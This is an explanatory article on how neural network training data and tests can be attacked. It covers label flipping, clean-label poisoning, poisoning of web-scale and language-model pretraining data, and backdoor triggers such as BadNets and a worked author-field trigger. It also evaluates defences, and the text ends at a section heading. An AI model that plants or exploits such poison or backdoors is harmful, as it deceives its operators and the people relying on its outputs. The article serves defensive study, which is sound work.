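# Security threats in the training and testing of neural networks, and the risk to the software that uses them

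## How neural networks are trained, tested and built into software

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from stored numbers, called weights, which an algorithm has fitted to examples. Companies use neural networks to recognise images, screen email and write text. They usually run them inside a larger piece of software, the host system, which feeds the network its inputs and acts on its outputs. This creates a security risk because people can change the network's behaviour by influencing the examples, or change what its operators believe about that behaviour by influencing the tests. Accidental errors in the examples or tests can have the same effects.

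Researchers in computer security took up the problem in the 2000s. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, asked whether an adversary could deliberately mis-train an intrusion detector or a spam filter, and sorted the possible attacks into classes. In 2012 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, added one crafted image to a training set of 100 handwritten digits, and in their illustrative runs the classifier's error rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. (A support vector machine is an older and simpler classifier than a neural network, and 100 examples is a tiny training set, so the size of the effect does not carry over to modern systems.)

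### What the network computes

For example, a mail gateway at an invented company strips the attachments out of each message and turns each attachment into a list of numbers, such as its size, how random its bytes look and whether it contains a macro. A neural network converts the list into a score between 0 and 1. The gateway blocks the attachment if the score is 0.5 or more and delivers it otherwise. The host system here is everything around the network, including the unpacking code, the threshold and the blocking rule.

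Between the list and the score, the network applies one function after another. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes this as

$$f(x) = f_n(f_{n-1}(\ldots f_2(f_1(x))))$$

where each $f_i$ is a layer, $n$ is the depth, $f_n$ is the output layer and the others are hidden layers. In the usual design a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and then applies a simple bend, for example replacing every negative number with zero. The bend matters. Without it, any stack of layers would collapse into a single layer.

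The extra layers let a network compute functions that a single linear layer cannot, such as whether two facts about an attachment disagree. Let $a$ be 1 if the attachment's name ends in ".pdf" and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 if its contents are a PDF and 0 otherwise. The attachment is suspicious when $a$ and $b$ differ. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert highlighted this limitation of single linear layers in 1969, as the chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* recounts. Two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0, a+b)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, a+b-1)$, are enough to overcome it. The output, $h_1 - 2h_2$, is 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 otherwise.

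A person can check that network by hand because it has few weights, whereas a large language model has billions. The language model works on the same principle, but its input is text and its output is a probability for each possible next piece of text.

### Loss, gradient descent and the test set

Nobody picks the weights of a real network by hand. The company collects a training set, say 200,000 attachments that analysts have labelled safe or malicious, and looks for weights that make the scores agree with the labels:

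$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

$\theta$ stands for all the weights, $n$ for the number of training examples, $x_i$ for an attachment and $y_i$ for its label (1 for malicious, 0 for safe). The loss $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. For the gateway, it could be $-\ln(\text{score})$ for a malicious file and $-\ln(1-\text{score})$ for a safe one.

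Gradient descent lowers the loss, starting from random weights. For each batch of examples, it calculates for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. It usually repeats this many thousands of times. It is not guaranteed to find the lowest possible loss, but in practice the loss often gets low enough for the network to be useful.

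Suppose a malicious attachment currently scores 0.20, so its loss is 1.61. For a last-layer weight whose input is 1, feeding a standard output unit, the slope of the loss is the score minus the label, 0.20 − 1 = −0.80. With a step size of 0.5, the weight rises by 0.40. Changing only that weight lifts the score to 0.27 and cuts the loss to 1.30. If somebody had labelled the same file safe, the slope would be +0.20, the weight would fall by 0.10, and the score would drop to 0.18. The algorithm works correctly in both cases, but the formula includes no check that $y_i$ is true. Data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training examples, exploits this.

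A second limitation of the formula is that it measures loss on old examples, which helps with new ones only if they resemble the old ones. Barreno and colleagues point out that researchers often assume this resemblance. A malware author who studies the gateway to get past it deliberately breaks that assumption.

Even if nobody has tampered with the training data, a low training loss proves little, because a lookup table that memorised all 200,000 files would have a loss of zero but could not classify a new file. The company wants to know the average loss over all future attachments, which it can never calculate exactly because nobody knows the distribution they will come from. The standard remedy is to estimate it on a test set of examples that the engineers withheld from training, as the chapter *Generalization* describes.

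Say the company withholds 10,000 attachments, 9,000 safe and 1,000 malicious. The network blocks 970 of the malicious ones and delivers 8,955 of the safe ones. Its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs it handles correctly, is 99.25%. If 50,000 attachments arrive each day and 500 of them are malicious, then at the same error rates the gateway lets through about 15 malicious files and blocks about 250 safe ones daily.

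That projection depends on the test files being both independent of the training set and typical of the real traffic. The course text *Estimating the risk with a test sample* states that without independence, the test error is no longer a valid estimate. Engineers can lose that independence without copying a single test file into the training set, if they keep adjusting the network's settings until the test score looks good.

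### From data to host system

**Collection.** The company takes attachments from its own mail and from public malware collections, which accept files from strangers. Biggio and colleagues noted that an attacker usually cannot alter an existing training database but may well be able to supply new data to it, for instance through online malware repositories or honeypots (decoy machines that attract and record attacks). A data supplier can therefore interfere without breaking into anything. If a trusted analyst assigns the labels, however, the attacker has to craft a file that the analyst will label as the attack requires.

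Engineers run training code, much of it from outside packages, often on rented machines. An insider or a package's author could alter the data or the code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes even the random number generator in the code that an attacker might modify. *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) considers four parties who might be untrustworthy: the cloud platform, the provider of the data or the starting model, the hardware manufacturer and the user. It counts 15 possible threat models, one for each combination of untrustworthy parties. Even if the cloud provider is honest, another customer of the same platform might intercept the work.

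Many companies retrain a network that someone else has published instead of starting from random weights, which gives the publisher influence over the result. Language models have more entry points for attackers because developers typically train them on internet text, then on example answers, and then on human ratings of the model's answers, and different people supply the data for each round.

A tester chooses the test set, runs the scoring program (the software that checks the outputs and computes the score) and reports the score. A tester under pressure to approve a release could drop files that lower the score. An engineer with access to the test set could let some of it get into the training data. Readers could not tell from the 99.25% score alone whether either had happened.

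**Packaging and loading.** The engineers save the weights and settings as a model file, which the gateway opens when it starts. Anyone who can replace the file before it reaches the gateway can replace the network, whether they are a publisher, an insider or someone who has taken over the download site. The code that opens the file usually comes from another package author.

From then on, anyone who can send an email can choose an input to the network. They can send an adversarial example, a file deliberately altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. In *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security grades design choices by how much they expose a system. The gateway does poorly on two of them, because its inputs come from the internet and it acts without human oversight. It does better on a third, because a sender learns at most whether the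 file arrived and never sees the score. The office also recommends treating every update of a model in use as the deployment of a new model. Owners who retrain the gateway every week would therefore have to repeat the whole path to deployment each time.

### Why reviewing the code is not enough

An older gateway would have rules that somebody wrote. If one line lets through every file from a particular sender, a reviewer can find the line, ask who added it and delete it. In the network, the same exception would be spread across many weights, none of which means much by itself. Compiled programs are hard to read too, but they have source code that a reviewer can read instead. The network has only the 200,000 attachments, the training code and the random starting point that produced its weights.

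Vassilev and colleagues conclude that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights for vulnerabilities as they can often audit open-source software. Some researchers try to trace what individual parts of a network do, and their work is listed in the NIST report among the proposed ways to find backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose). But this tracing gives only a partial understanding of the network and is much less thorough than a line-by-line review.

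Cryptographers can prove some algorithms secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in common use. Small neural networks can be verified mathematically. In 2022 the Federal Office for Information Security recommended complete verification for networks of up to about 10,000 neurons and six layers, and looser approximations for networks of up to about 100,000 neurons and ten layers. Such verification proves only that small changes to a given input will not change the output.

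Most of the assurance must therefore come from testing. Testers of ordinary software work from a specification, which states what the program must do with a given input. The gateway's only specification of "malicious" is the set of labelled examples. It is tested on a sample, and a good result is evidence about inputs that resemble that sample. A network with a backdoor will pass if the test set contains no file with the trigger.

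Ordinary security work is still necessary. The German office's guidelines assume that standard protections are in place, and strict access control would stop an insider from swapping the model file. But it would not stop a poisoned sample from coming in through the honeypot, because the company collects those samples on purpose.

### The three security properties and the NIST classification

Security engineers assess whether a system protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means information reaches only the people entitled to it. Integrity means the system does what its owners intend and nobody has improperly altered its data. Availability means legitimate users get timely and reliable service.

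For the gateway, confidentiality fails if an outsider recovers a customer's contract from the weights, or copies the weights themselves. Integrity fails if an attacker gets a malicious file delivered. Availability fails if the gateway becomes too slow or blocks so many safe files that the administrators switch it off. Barreno and colleagues considered that last case in 2006. An attacker may find it easier to make the administrators switch off the filter than to get a malicious file past it.

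The NIST classification uses the same properties as attackers' goals, though it follows the field's habit of writing "privacy" where other security engineers would write "confidentiality". It sorts attacks along five dimensions:

| Dimension | Categories | At the mail gateway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of system | Predictive (returns a label or number) or generative (produces text, images and so on) | Predictive |
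| Stage | Training or deployment | A planted sample in a malware repository, or a disguised file in today's mail |
| Goal | Break availability, integrity or privacy; for generative systems also misuse, meaning getting round the owner's restrictions | Usually integrity: get one file delivered |
| Access | Control over training data, the model, source code or the inputs at deployment; or only the ability to send queries | Every outsider can send files; only insiders and suppliers can reach the rest |
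| Knowledge | White-box (everything), black-box (little or nothing), gray-box (in between) | An outsider begins near black-box |

An attacker may control training examples but not their labels, and the classification lists that restriction separately. In generative systems, an attacker may also control resources, such as a web page that the model reads while it works.

The knowledge row needs the most care, because "black-box" describes only what an attacker knows now. Attackers can learn more, and a defence that works only while they don't know about it is weak. The Federal Office for Information Security therefore advises evaluating a system against both an attacker who knows nothing about it and one who knows everything.

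In the NIST vocabulary, "testing data control" refers to the inputs that a model receives after deployment, not to the test set. Vassilev and colleagues name testing among the phases that attacks can cover, but their index of attacks has no class for corrupting the test set, the scoring program or the reported score. They also leave out failures that involve no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy. The index therefore has no entry for the tester who drops the awkward files from the gateway's test set, although the decision to install the network depends on the score that tester reports.

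## Corrupted training data

Anyone who can add files to the gateway's training set can move the network's weights. The hard part for an attacker is predicting where the weights will go. Researchers write the task as two optimisation problems, one nested in the other:

$$\max_{P}\; A\big(\theta^{*}(P)\big), \qquad \theta^{*}(P)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D\cup P}\ell\big(f_{\theta}(x),\,y\big)$$

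$D$ is the honest training set, and $P$ is the set of examples that the attacker controls. The poison fraction is the size of $P$ divided by the size of $D$ and $P$ combined. The right-hand part is ordinary training on honest and poisoned examples together, which produces the weights $\theta^{*}(P)$. The attacker looks for the $P$ that maximizes $A$, which measures how well those weights serve the attacker. If the attacker wants one malicious file delivered, $A$ could be 1 minus the score that the trained network gives that file.

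### A threshold worked by hand

In a simplified example, a rule that uses one feature, a suspicion score from 0 to 10, replaces the network. To train it, the company averages the scores of its benign files and those of its malicious files separately, then puts the threshold halfway between the two means. Its 100 benign files have a mean of 2 and its 100 malicious files have a mean of 8, so the threshold is 5. The gateway blocks a malicious file that scores 5.5.

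The attacker adds 25 files that score 10, all labelled benign. The benign mean rises to (100 × 2 + 25 × 10) / 125 = 3.6 and the threshold to (3.6 + 8) / 2 = 5.8, so the file that scores 5.5 is now classified as benign.

That arithmetic is the inner problem, and the outer problem is to choose the additions well. The attacker needs fewer than 25 files. The threshold passes 5.5 once the benign mean passes 3, which takes 15 files scoring 10, so the poison fraction could have been 7% instead of 11%.

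Grusho, Grusho and colleagues (2024), in *Logic of deception in machine learning*, analysed a similarly simple model, whose features depend only on which kind of element is in the majority. They showed how altered training samples could cause wrong classifications and introduce errors, and even malicious code, into the surrounding software. They take the model's simplicity as a sign that they have correctly identified the causal logic of real attacks. That inference seems hasty, because a multilayer network responds to poisoned data differently from a rule that counts or averages.

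The averaging rule has one adjustable number, which the attacker's files have to shift despite the influence of 100 untampered files. Once it shifts, every file between 5 and 5.8 gets through, including files the attacker has no interest in. A multilayer network has enough weights to fit a few unusual examples while leaving its other answers almost unchanged, so poisoning a much smaller fraction of the training data can be enough.

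With a neural network, the attacker can no longer solve the inner problem with a line of arithmetic, because testing one candidate for $P$ exactly means training a whole network. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes the exact problem as intractable for deep networks. Earlier researchers had tried approximations that failed, and had concluded that neural networks resist poisoning better than other learning algorithms. *MetaPoison* reported an approximation that worked, even against networks that started from random weights.

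### Attacks on overall accuracy and attacks on one answer

Some attackers want the model to perform worse overall. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters, in which the attacker sends spam full of words from ordinary mail. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts blocking legitimate messages. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) cites a result in which an attacker who could modify 3% of the training set cut test accuracy by 11%, even against strong defences. An owner with a trustworthy test set would notice such a drop.

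Other attackers want to change the answer for one chosen input. The gateway's test on 10,000 withheld attachments would probably give 99.25% both before and after such an attack, because the attacker's file is not among the 10,000. (Attackers can also use poison to make a model leak more about its training data.)

A crude way for an attacker who controls the labels to get a file delivered is to submit that same file as training data, labelled "safe", so that the network memorises it. Flipping labels to severely reduce overall accuracy is less efficient, and Vassilev and colleagues note that it may require changing a large percentage of the training set.

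At the gateway, though, analysts assign the labels and will catch an obvious piece of malware marked "safe", so an attack in which every label is correct is more worrying.

### Correctly labelled poison

Shafahi and colleagues built such an attack for images. The attacker picks a target image $t$, say a particular fish that the network should call a dog, and a base image $b$, an ordinary dog. The poison $p$ is the solution of

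$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|g(x)-g(t)\|^{2}+\beta\,\|x-b\|^{2}$$

where $g(x)$ is the list of numbers that the network's last hidden layer produces for image $x$. The first term pulls the poison towards the fish as the network represents it. The second keeps it close to the dog in its pixels, and $\beta$ sets the balance. A person sees a dog and labels it "dog", correctly. To fit that label, training has to place a point right beside the fish on the dog side of the boundary, and the fish usually goes with it.

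Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on a network whose layers were all frozen except the last, a common way to reuse a published model. They trained the last layer on about 1,800 images of dogs and fish plus one poison image, and repeated the experiment for 1,099 different targets. The attack worked every time. Test accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and the boundary between the two classes rotated by an average of 23 degrees. They point out that the setting favored the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example, including the poison image.

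When the researchers retrained all the layers of a small network, a single poison image failed. The early layers adjusted until the poison looked like its own class again, and the network's representation of the target did not move. To get round this, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into 50 different base images. The network could no longer separate the target from all 50, and the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. This time training moved the target's representation across the final boundary. The boundary itself hardly moved, so inspecting only the last layer would have revealed nothing odd.

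The attacker in these experiments knew the model's weights. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, crafted poison that also worked on networks the attacker could not inspect. Gradient matching, a later method, avoids much of the two-level problem. The attacker crafts the poison so that the weight changes that help the network fit the poison also make the network misclassify the target.

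Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, retested three of these attacks on one benchmark, with 500 poison images among 50,000. The 2018 method of Shafahi and colleagues, which had a reported success rate of 100% on a more favourable task, succeeded in only 15–35% of trials. Bullseye Polytope, a successor that surrounds the target with poison, succeeded in 95–100%, and gradient matching succeeded in 75–100% against networks that started from random weights. On a second dataset with 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 30% of trials.

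Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, where an attacker can slightly change any pixel and still have a valid picture. But changing one byte of an attachment may stop it from opening.

Text models raise a different problem, because developers train them on pages that nobody labels. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on data that included between 0.001% and 0.1% poisoned text, which favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models then assigned higher probability to completions that favoured the attacker's chosen company.

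Graf and colleagues then trained the models further on clean examples of good answers. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million weights, and less than 15% remained in one with 709 million. That trend is encouraging for developers of large models, but the largest model tested had only 1.3 billion weights, and the researchers compared probabilities instead of reading what the models wrote.

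### How poison gets in

An insider with write access can edit the stored training examples directly. When a company outsources labelling, it gives strangers control over the labels but not the images. These may be crowd workers or a firm that labels the data with its own model.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced an attack called FLIP that needs nothing more. It changes 1,500 of 50,000 labels and leaves every image as it was. The resulting network sent 99.7% of one class's images to the attacker's class whenever they carried a trigger, and lost about three points of ordinary accuracy. (In shared training, participants can also send poisoned weight updates.)

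Outsiders can send their poison in through the front door. Vassilev and colleagues list three cases from practice:

- Users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter, corrupted it in less than 24 hours in 2016.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mis-train Gmail's spam filter.
- Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, so that the malware service VirusTotal would misclassify the family.

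All three systems kept learning from new data after release, which gave the attackers time to study a working model before they poisoned it.

#### Web pages that change after somebody lists them

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after the maintainer checked them. Domain names expire in the meantime, and anyone who buys one can change the images at its addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that, for $60 a year, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists of several hundred million images each. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M (about 200,000 images) or 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older and much smaller collection of faces.

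Someone who buys a domain can replace its images but not their captions. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for image addresses on domains they could buy whose captions already contained the label they wanted. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. They changed the model's classification of a chosen image in 60% of attempts. When they instead tried to make a filter mark a harmless image as indecent, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

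The researchers also bought some of the domains and logged the visitors, while serving no images. They recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They then searched for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack and found none. The closest match was a domain whose new owner served advertisements. The search covered two datasets up to 2022, so it offers little reassurance about later years.

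A maintainer can block this attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if a single byte changes. The user's software then discards any image that does not match its hash. Six of the datasets' maintainers adopted such checks. However, websites often resize and re-encode images for innocent reasons, which also changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues found 183 million altered images in their August 2022 download of LAION-400M, which suggests that a strict check would have discarded more than 40% of the dataset. A match proves only that the image is the one the maintainer saw, so the check does not help if the attacker altered the image before the maintainer hashed it.

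Wikipedia has a related weakness. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot software copies articles in a predictable order. If an attacker edits a page just before the software copies it, the text stays in that snapshot even after editors remove it from the site. Carlini and colleagues suggested randomising the order or holding back new edits until trusted moderators have had time to review them.

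#### Comment sections

Graf and colleagues asked whether an attacker who owns no web pages could get text into training data by posting comments. About 3.4% of the crawled pages they sampled had a comment section. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters that developers use to clean web text. Multiplying these rates, they estimated that 0.13% of crawled pages could carry an attacker's comment into training data. That is about twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to one recent open training set. Advertisements did not work because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers save.

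At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the final set, the number that earlier work had found was enough to plant a backdoor. By the same figures, an attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would need to try only about 6,300. Both numbers are probably too low. Graf and colleagues simulated the posting to avoid harming real sites and counted every page with a comment section as open to the attacker, but moderators and spam filters would remove some comments before a crawler arrived.

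Researchers who build security tools do not always check their training data either. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research on language models, found that 4.2% of the papers it examined had trained on scraped data without checking its integrity, that another 23.6% had probably done so, and that none of these papers discussed the risk.

### Nightshade and Poison Fountain

Some people now poison data openly, as a protest. Nightshade, a tool for artists, alters images almost invisibly so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong associations. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times within five days of its release. It also reports that, in the developers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt what the generator Stable Diffusion XL produced for a given prompt. Other researchers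 have since weakened protections of this kind with steps as simple as upscaling the image. The download count is weak evidence of damage because it does not show how many altered images reached a training set or survived its preparation.

Poison Fountain launched in January 2026. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that its organisers call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and say they want to damage it. They ask website owners to hide links that lead crawlers to an endless supply of faulty code. An anonymous source said that the members work for large American AI companies. At launch, nobody knew whether developers could filter out the faulty code.

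Zhang and colleagues have since investigated part of that question. They inspected samples of Poison Fountain's code and found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of them. When they ran the code through a public cleaning pipeline for training data, it kept 93.6% of the poisoned code and 95.0% of real code from GitHub, so it hardly distinguished between them. They also studied crawler tarpits, which trap crawlers in mazes of generated pages. One filter setup kept 16.4% of the tarpit text, but 91.9% after the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph, because such filters check the form of a document and not whether it is correct.

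Some of this material has reached the archives that developers use. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from tarpits and a poisoning service in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. One tarpit page had reached FineWeb, a dataset that developers can train on directly.

None of this shows that a model got worse, and there is reason to doubt that it would. Carlini and colleagues observe that large networks tolerate a lot of random noise, while a tiny amount of poisoned data works if an attacker designs it to push the model in one direction. Thousands of unrelated bugs are more like random noise, unless the generated errors share a pattern that a model could learn.

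TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that filtering makes commercial chatbots hard to poison, and that the specialised models of hospitals and banks are easier targets. The article offers no measurements, and the 93.6% figure casts doubt on its claim about commercial chatbots. Its claim about specialised models is plausible even without measurements, because one per cent of the gateway's training set is 2,000 files, which one person could upload.

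### Testing the defences

#### Outlier filters

The oldest defence is to delete examples that look out of place. Suppose the company with the one-feature rule discards every benign-labelled file that scores above 6. This removes all 25 poisoned files. An attacker who knows the cut-off can still send files that score exactly 6, but needs 34 of them, roughly double the 15 that would have been enough without the filter.

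Another early method removes a training example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. This can catch attacks on overall accuracy, but it misses poison images that barely change accuracy.

Filters can also remove a lot of clean data. EPIC deletes examples that affect training differently from the rest. In one of Han and colleagues' settings, it reduced the success rate of the gradient matching attack from 95% to 5%, but to do so it deleted about 20,000 of the 50,000 images, including fewer than 100 of the 500 poisoned ones.

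#### Cleaning from a verified subset

Some defenders compare the training data with a few examples that an expert has checked. This defence can fail if the expert misses even one poisoned example. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned examples that had correct labels, and in which a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector perform worse than guessing.

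Their own method, SAGE, uses confirmed examples of both poisoned and clean images. It first trains a network on a separate image collection, so that similar images get similar internal representations. Then it compares each training image with 22 verified images (two clean ones from each of ten classes and two known poisons) and deletes it if a weighted vote of its closest matches classifies it as poison. Against the three attacks they had re-measured, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average, deleted no more than 2% of the training set and cut the attack success rate to between 0 and 5%.

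Those are the best results of any method in the comparison, but accuracy fell by around five points for networks trained from scratch. With that loss, a gateway that checks 50,000 attachments a day would make 2,500 more mistakes daily. The defender must also already have two confirmed poisons of the right kind, so somebody must have detected and analysed the attack first. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could also try to make new poison resemble the verified clean images.

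#### Label audits

When only the labels are wrong, one can check whether each example's label agrees with those of its nearest neighbours. The result depends on how similarity is measured. Dey and Islam ran one such check on FLIP's flipped labels, varying only the network that measured similarity. They scored the check by the probability that it ranks a flipped label as more suspicious than a correct one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

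| Network that measured similarity | Score, dogs relabelled as cats |
| --- | --- |
| Trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| Public image model that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| Trained on clean labels (a control that no real defender has) | 0.995 |

A network that has learned to fit the false labels is poor at identifying them. This matters in practice because several standard defences look for poisoning in such a network. The gateway's owners would need a model of attachments not trained on the suspect labels, and such a model may be harder to find for file types than for photographs.

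A high score for detecting flipped labels did not guarantee a safe model. Dey and Islam retrained the network after every clean-up and measured what remained of the attack. For dogs and cats, a rival method detected flipped labels better than their preferred audit but left the attack 2.6 times as successful. Their audit removed the attack entirely for one pair of classes, discarding 6% of the training data, but about a quarter of the attack survived on three harder pairs. Deleting more of the flipped labels stopped helping past a certain point. The audit that had performed best was the first to fail when the attacker knew which audit to expect.

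#### Certified bounds

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change a given answer. Vassilev and colleagues list Deep Partition Aggregation among these defences. The defender splits the training set into separate groups, trains one model on each and combines the models' answers by vote.

Suppose the company splits its 200,000 attachments into 1,000 groups of about 200, and 900 of the models vote to block a certain file while 100 vote to deliver it. Each file the attacker adds lands in one group and can change at most one vote. The attacker needs to change 400 votes to reach a tie, so no set of 399 added files can get this one delivered.

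The proof requires the rule that assigns files to groups to depend only on each file's own contents, because otherwise adding one file could move others to different groups. Training must also be repeatable, and the models must not share anything the attacker could have tampered with, such as a pretrained starting point. The guarantee applies to each answer separately, and that answer may still be wrong for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Each model learns from only 200 files, which will usually make it less accurate.

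Other methods add noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. Differential privacy, which was designed to protect the people in a dataset, has this effect, but it too tends to lower accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues also cite an impossibility result for defenses against attacks that target a subgroup of inputs, such as all invoices from one supplier.

The gateway's weak point is the bound of 399 files, which is 0.2% of the training set and a fifth of the poison fraction in Han and colleagues' experiments. An attacker could exceed it because the honeypot accepts any number of files from anyone. The company could make the bound useful by capping how many training files it takes from any one source, but it would then have to know which files came from the same person.

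## Backdoors and the triggers that activate them

An attacker who poisons the training data to get one file delivered has to choose that file before training starts. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose later. The network learns to react to a trigger, such as a short string in a document's author field, and from then on the attacker can put that string in any file. (Someone who controls the training code or the model file can plant a backdoor without touching the data.)

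### How a trigger becomes a rule

Suppose the gateway's network has an input $t$ that is 1 when an attachment's author field contains the string "heron-41" and 0 otherwise. The weight on $t$ starts at zero. An insider adds malicious files that contain the string and labels them safe. Without the string, each file would score 0.95, and the gateway would block it.

The slope of the loss is again the score minus the label, this time multiplied by $t$. On the first poisoned file, the slope is (0.95 − 0) × 1 = 0.95. With a step size of 0.5, the weight falls by 0.475 and the file's score drops to 0.92. After the next poisoned file, the score is 0.88. After eight poisoned files, the weight is about −3.1 and a malicious file with the string scores 0.47, so the gateway delivers it. The same file without the string still scores 0.95.

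Training on clean files does not undo this. For a clean file $t$ is 0, so the slope for this weight is 0 whatever the label, and even a million clean files would leave the weight at the value the eight poisoned files gave it.

The example makes the attack easier than it would be on a real network, because it changes only one weight and gives the trigger its own input. A real network has to detect the trigger using weights that also process ordinary files. Learning to do this takes more training examples, and the ordinary files also affect the detector during training. Even so, training tends to keep the detector if it lowers the loss on poisoned files without raising it much on ordinary ones.

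### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the backdoor attack on neural networks. It describes a customer who pays an outside company to train a network, tests the result on examples the company has never seen, and accepts it if accuracy reaches an agreed target.

Their first network read handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They copied randomly chosen training images, lit that pixel in each copy and labelled the copy as the next digit, so a 3 with the pixel was labelled 4. The network trained on the originals and these copies misread 0.48% of the clean test images, compared with 0.50% for a network trained only on the originals. The backdoored network gave the next digit for more than 99% of the images with the pixel.

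They also examined the filters in the network's first layer, which are small tables of weights that the network slides across the image to find simple shapes. Some of these filters had learned to detect the trigger.

A second network sorted American traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The researchers pasted a picture the size of a sticky note onto stop signs in the training images and relabelled them as speed limits. They tried three pictures:

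| Trigger | Accuracy on clean signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | not measured |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

They then stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is only one photograph, but it shows that the trigger could work outside the dataset.

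The attack's one clear weakness was that it needed a lot of poisoned data. Gu and colleagues reported as a notable success that the digit attack worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set. At the gateway, 10% would be more than 20,000 files.

#### What survived retraining

Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives when a company retrains a published network. They took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs, kept its image-processing layers and retrained the remaining layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, was 70.2% accurate on signs with the trigger.

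The backdoor survived, but it caused extra mistakes instead of one chosen answer. It survived because the neurons that reacted to the trigger were in the layers that the user had kept. When the researchers multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean signs. An attacker who can only add training examples could not do this, because it requires editing the weights directly.

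### Why clean accuracy cannot reveal a trigger

An attacker with a backdoor wants high scores on two measures at once:

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\Pr\big[f(x)=y\big],\qquad \text{attack success rate}=\Pr\big[f(\tau(x))=y_t\big]$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary input and $y$ its correct answer, $\tau(x)$ is the same input with the trigger added, and $y_t$ is the answer the attacker wants. The attack success rate usually counts only inputs whose correct answer is not $y_t$.

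Accuracy and attack success rate are measured on different inputs. Two versions of the gateway's network could give identical scores to every file without "heron-41" in the author field, while the first blocks malicious files that contain the string and the second delivers them all. The attack success rate would be close to zero for the first version and 100% for the second. If none of the 10,000 test files contained the string, both would still have an accuracy of 99.25%. If one test file contained it, their accuracies would differ by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

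A customer who checks only that a model exceeds a target accuracy will not learn whether it has a backdoor trigger. The attacker also has a reason to train the model well, because the customer would reject one below the target.

The attack success rate also needs a baseline, because a trigger can cause errors even in a network without a backdoor. In another of the traffic-sign experiments, a yellow square lowered such a network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it hid part of the sign. The backdoored network, which the researchers had trained to give random wrong answers when the square was present, had an accuracy of 1.3% on signs with the square, so only the difference between 82.0% and 1.3% is due to the backdoor.

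Some researchers add a third measure, how often the model behaves normally when an input contains a similar but incorrect trigger. A backdoor that reacts to "heron-42" as well as "heron-41" is more likely to activate by accident, which may lead someone to investigate.

### How strong a trigger has to be

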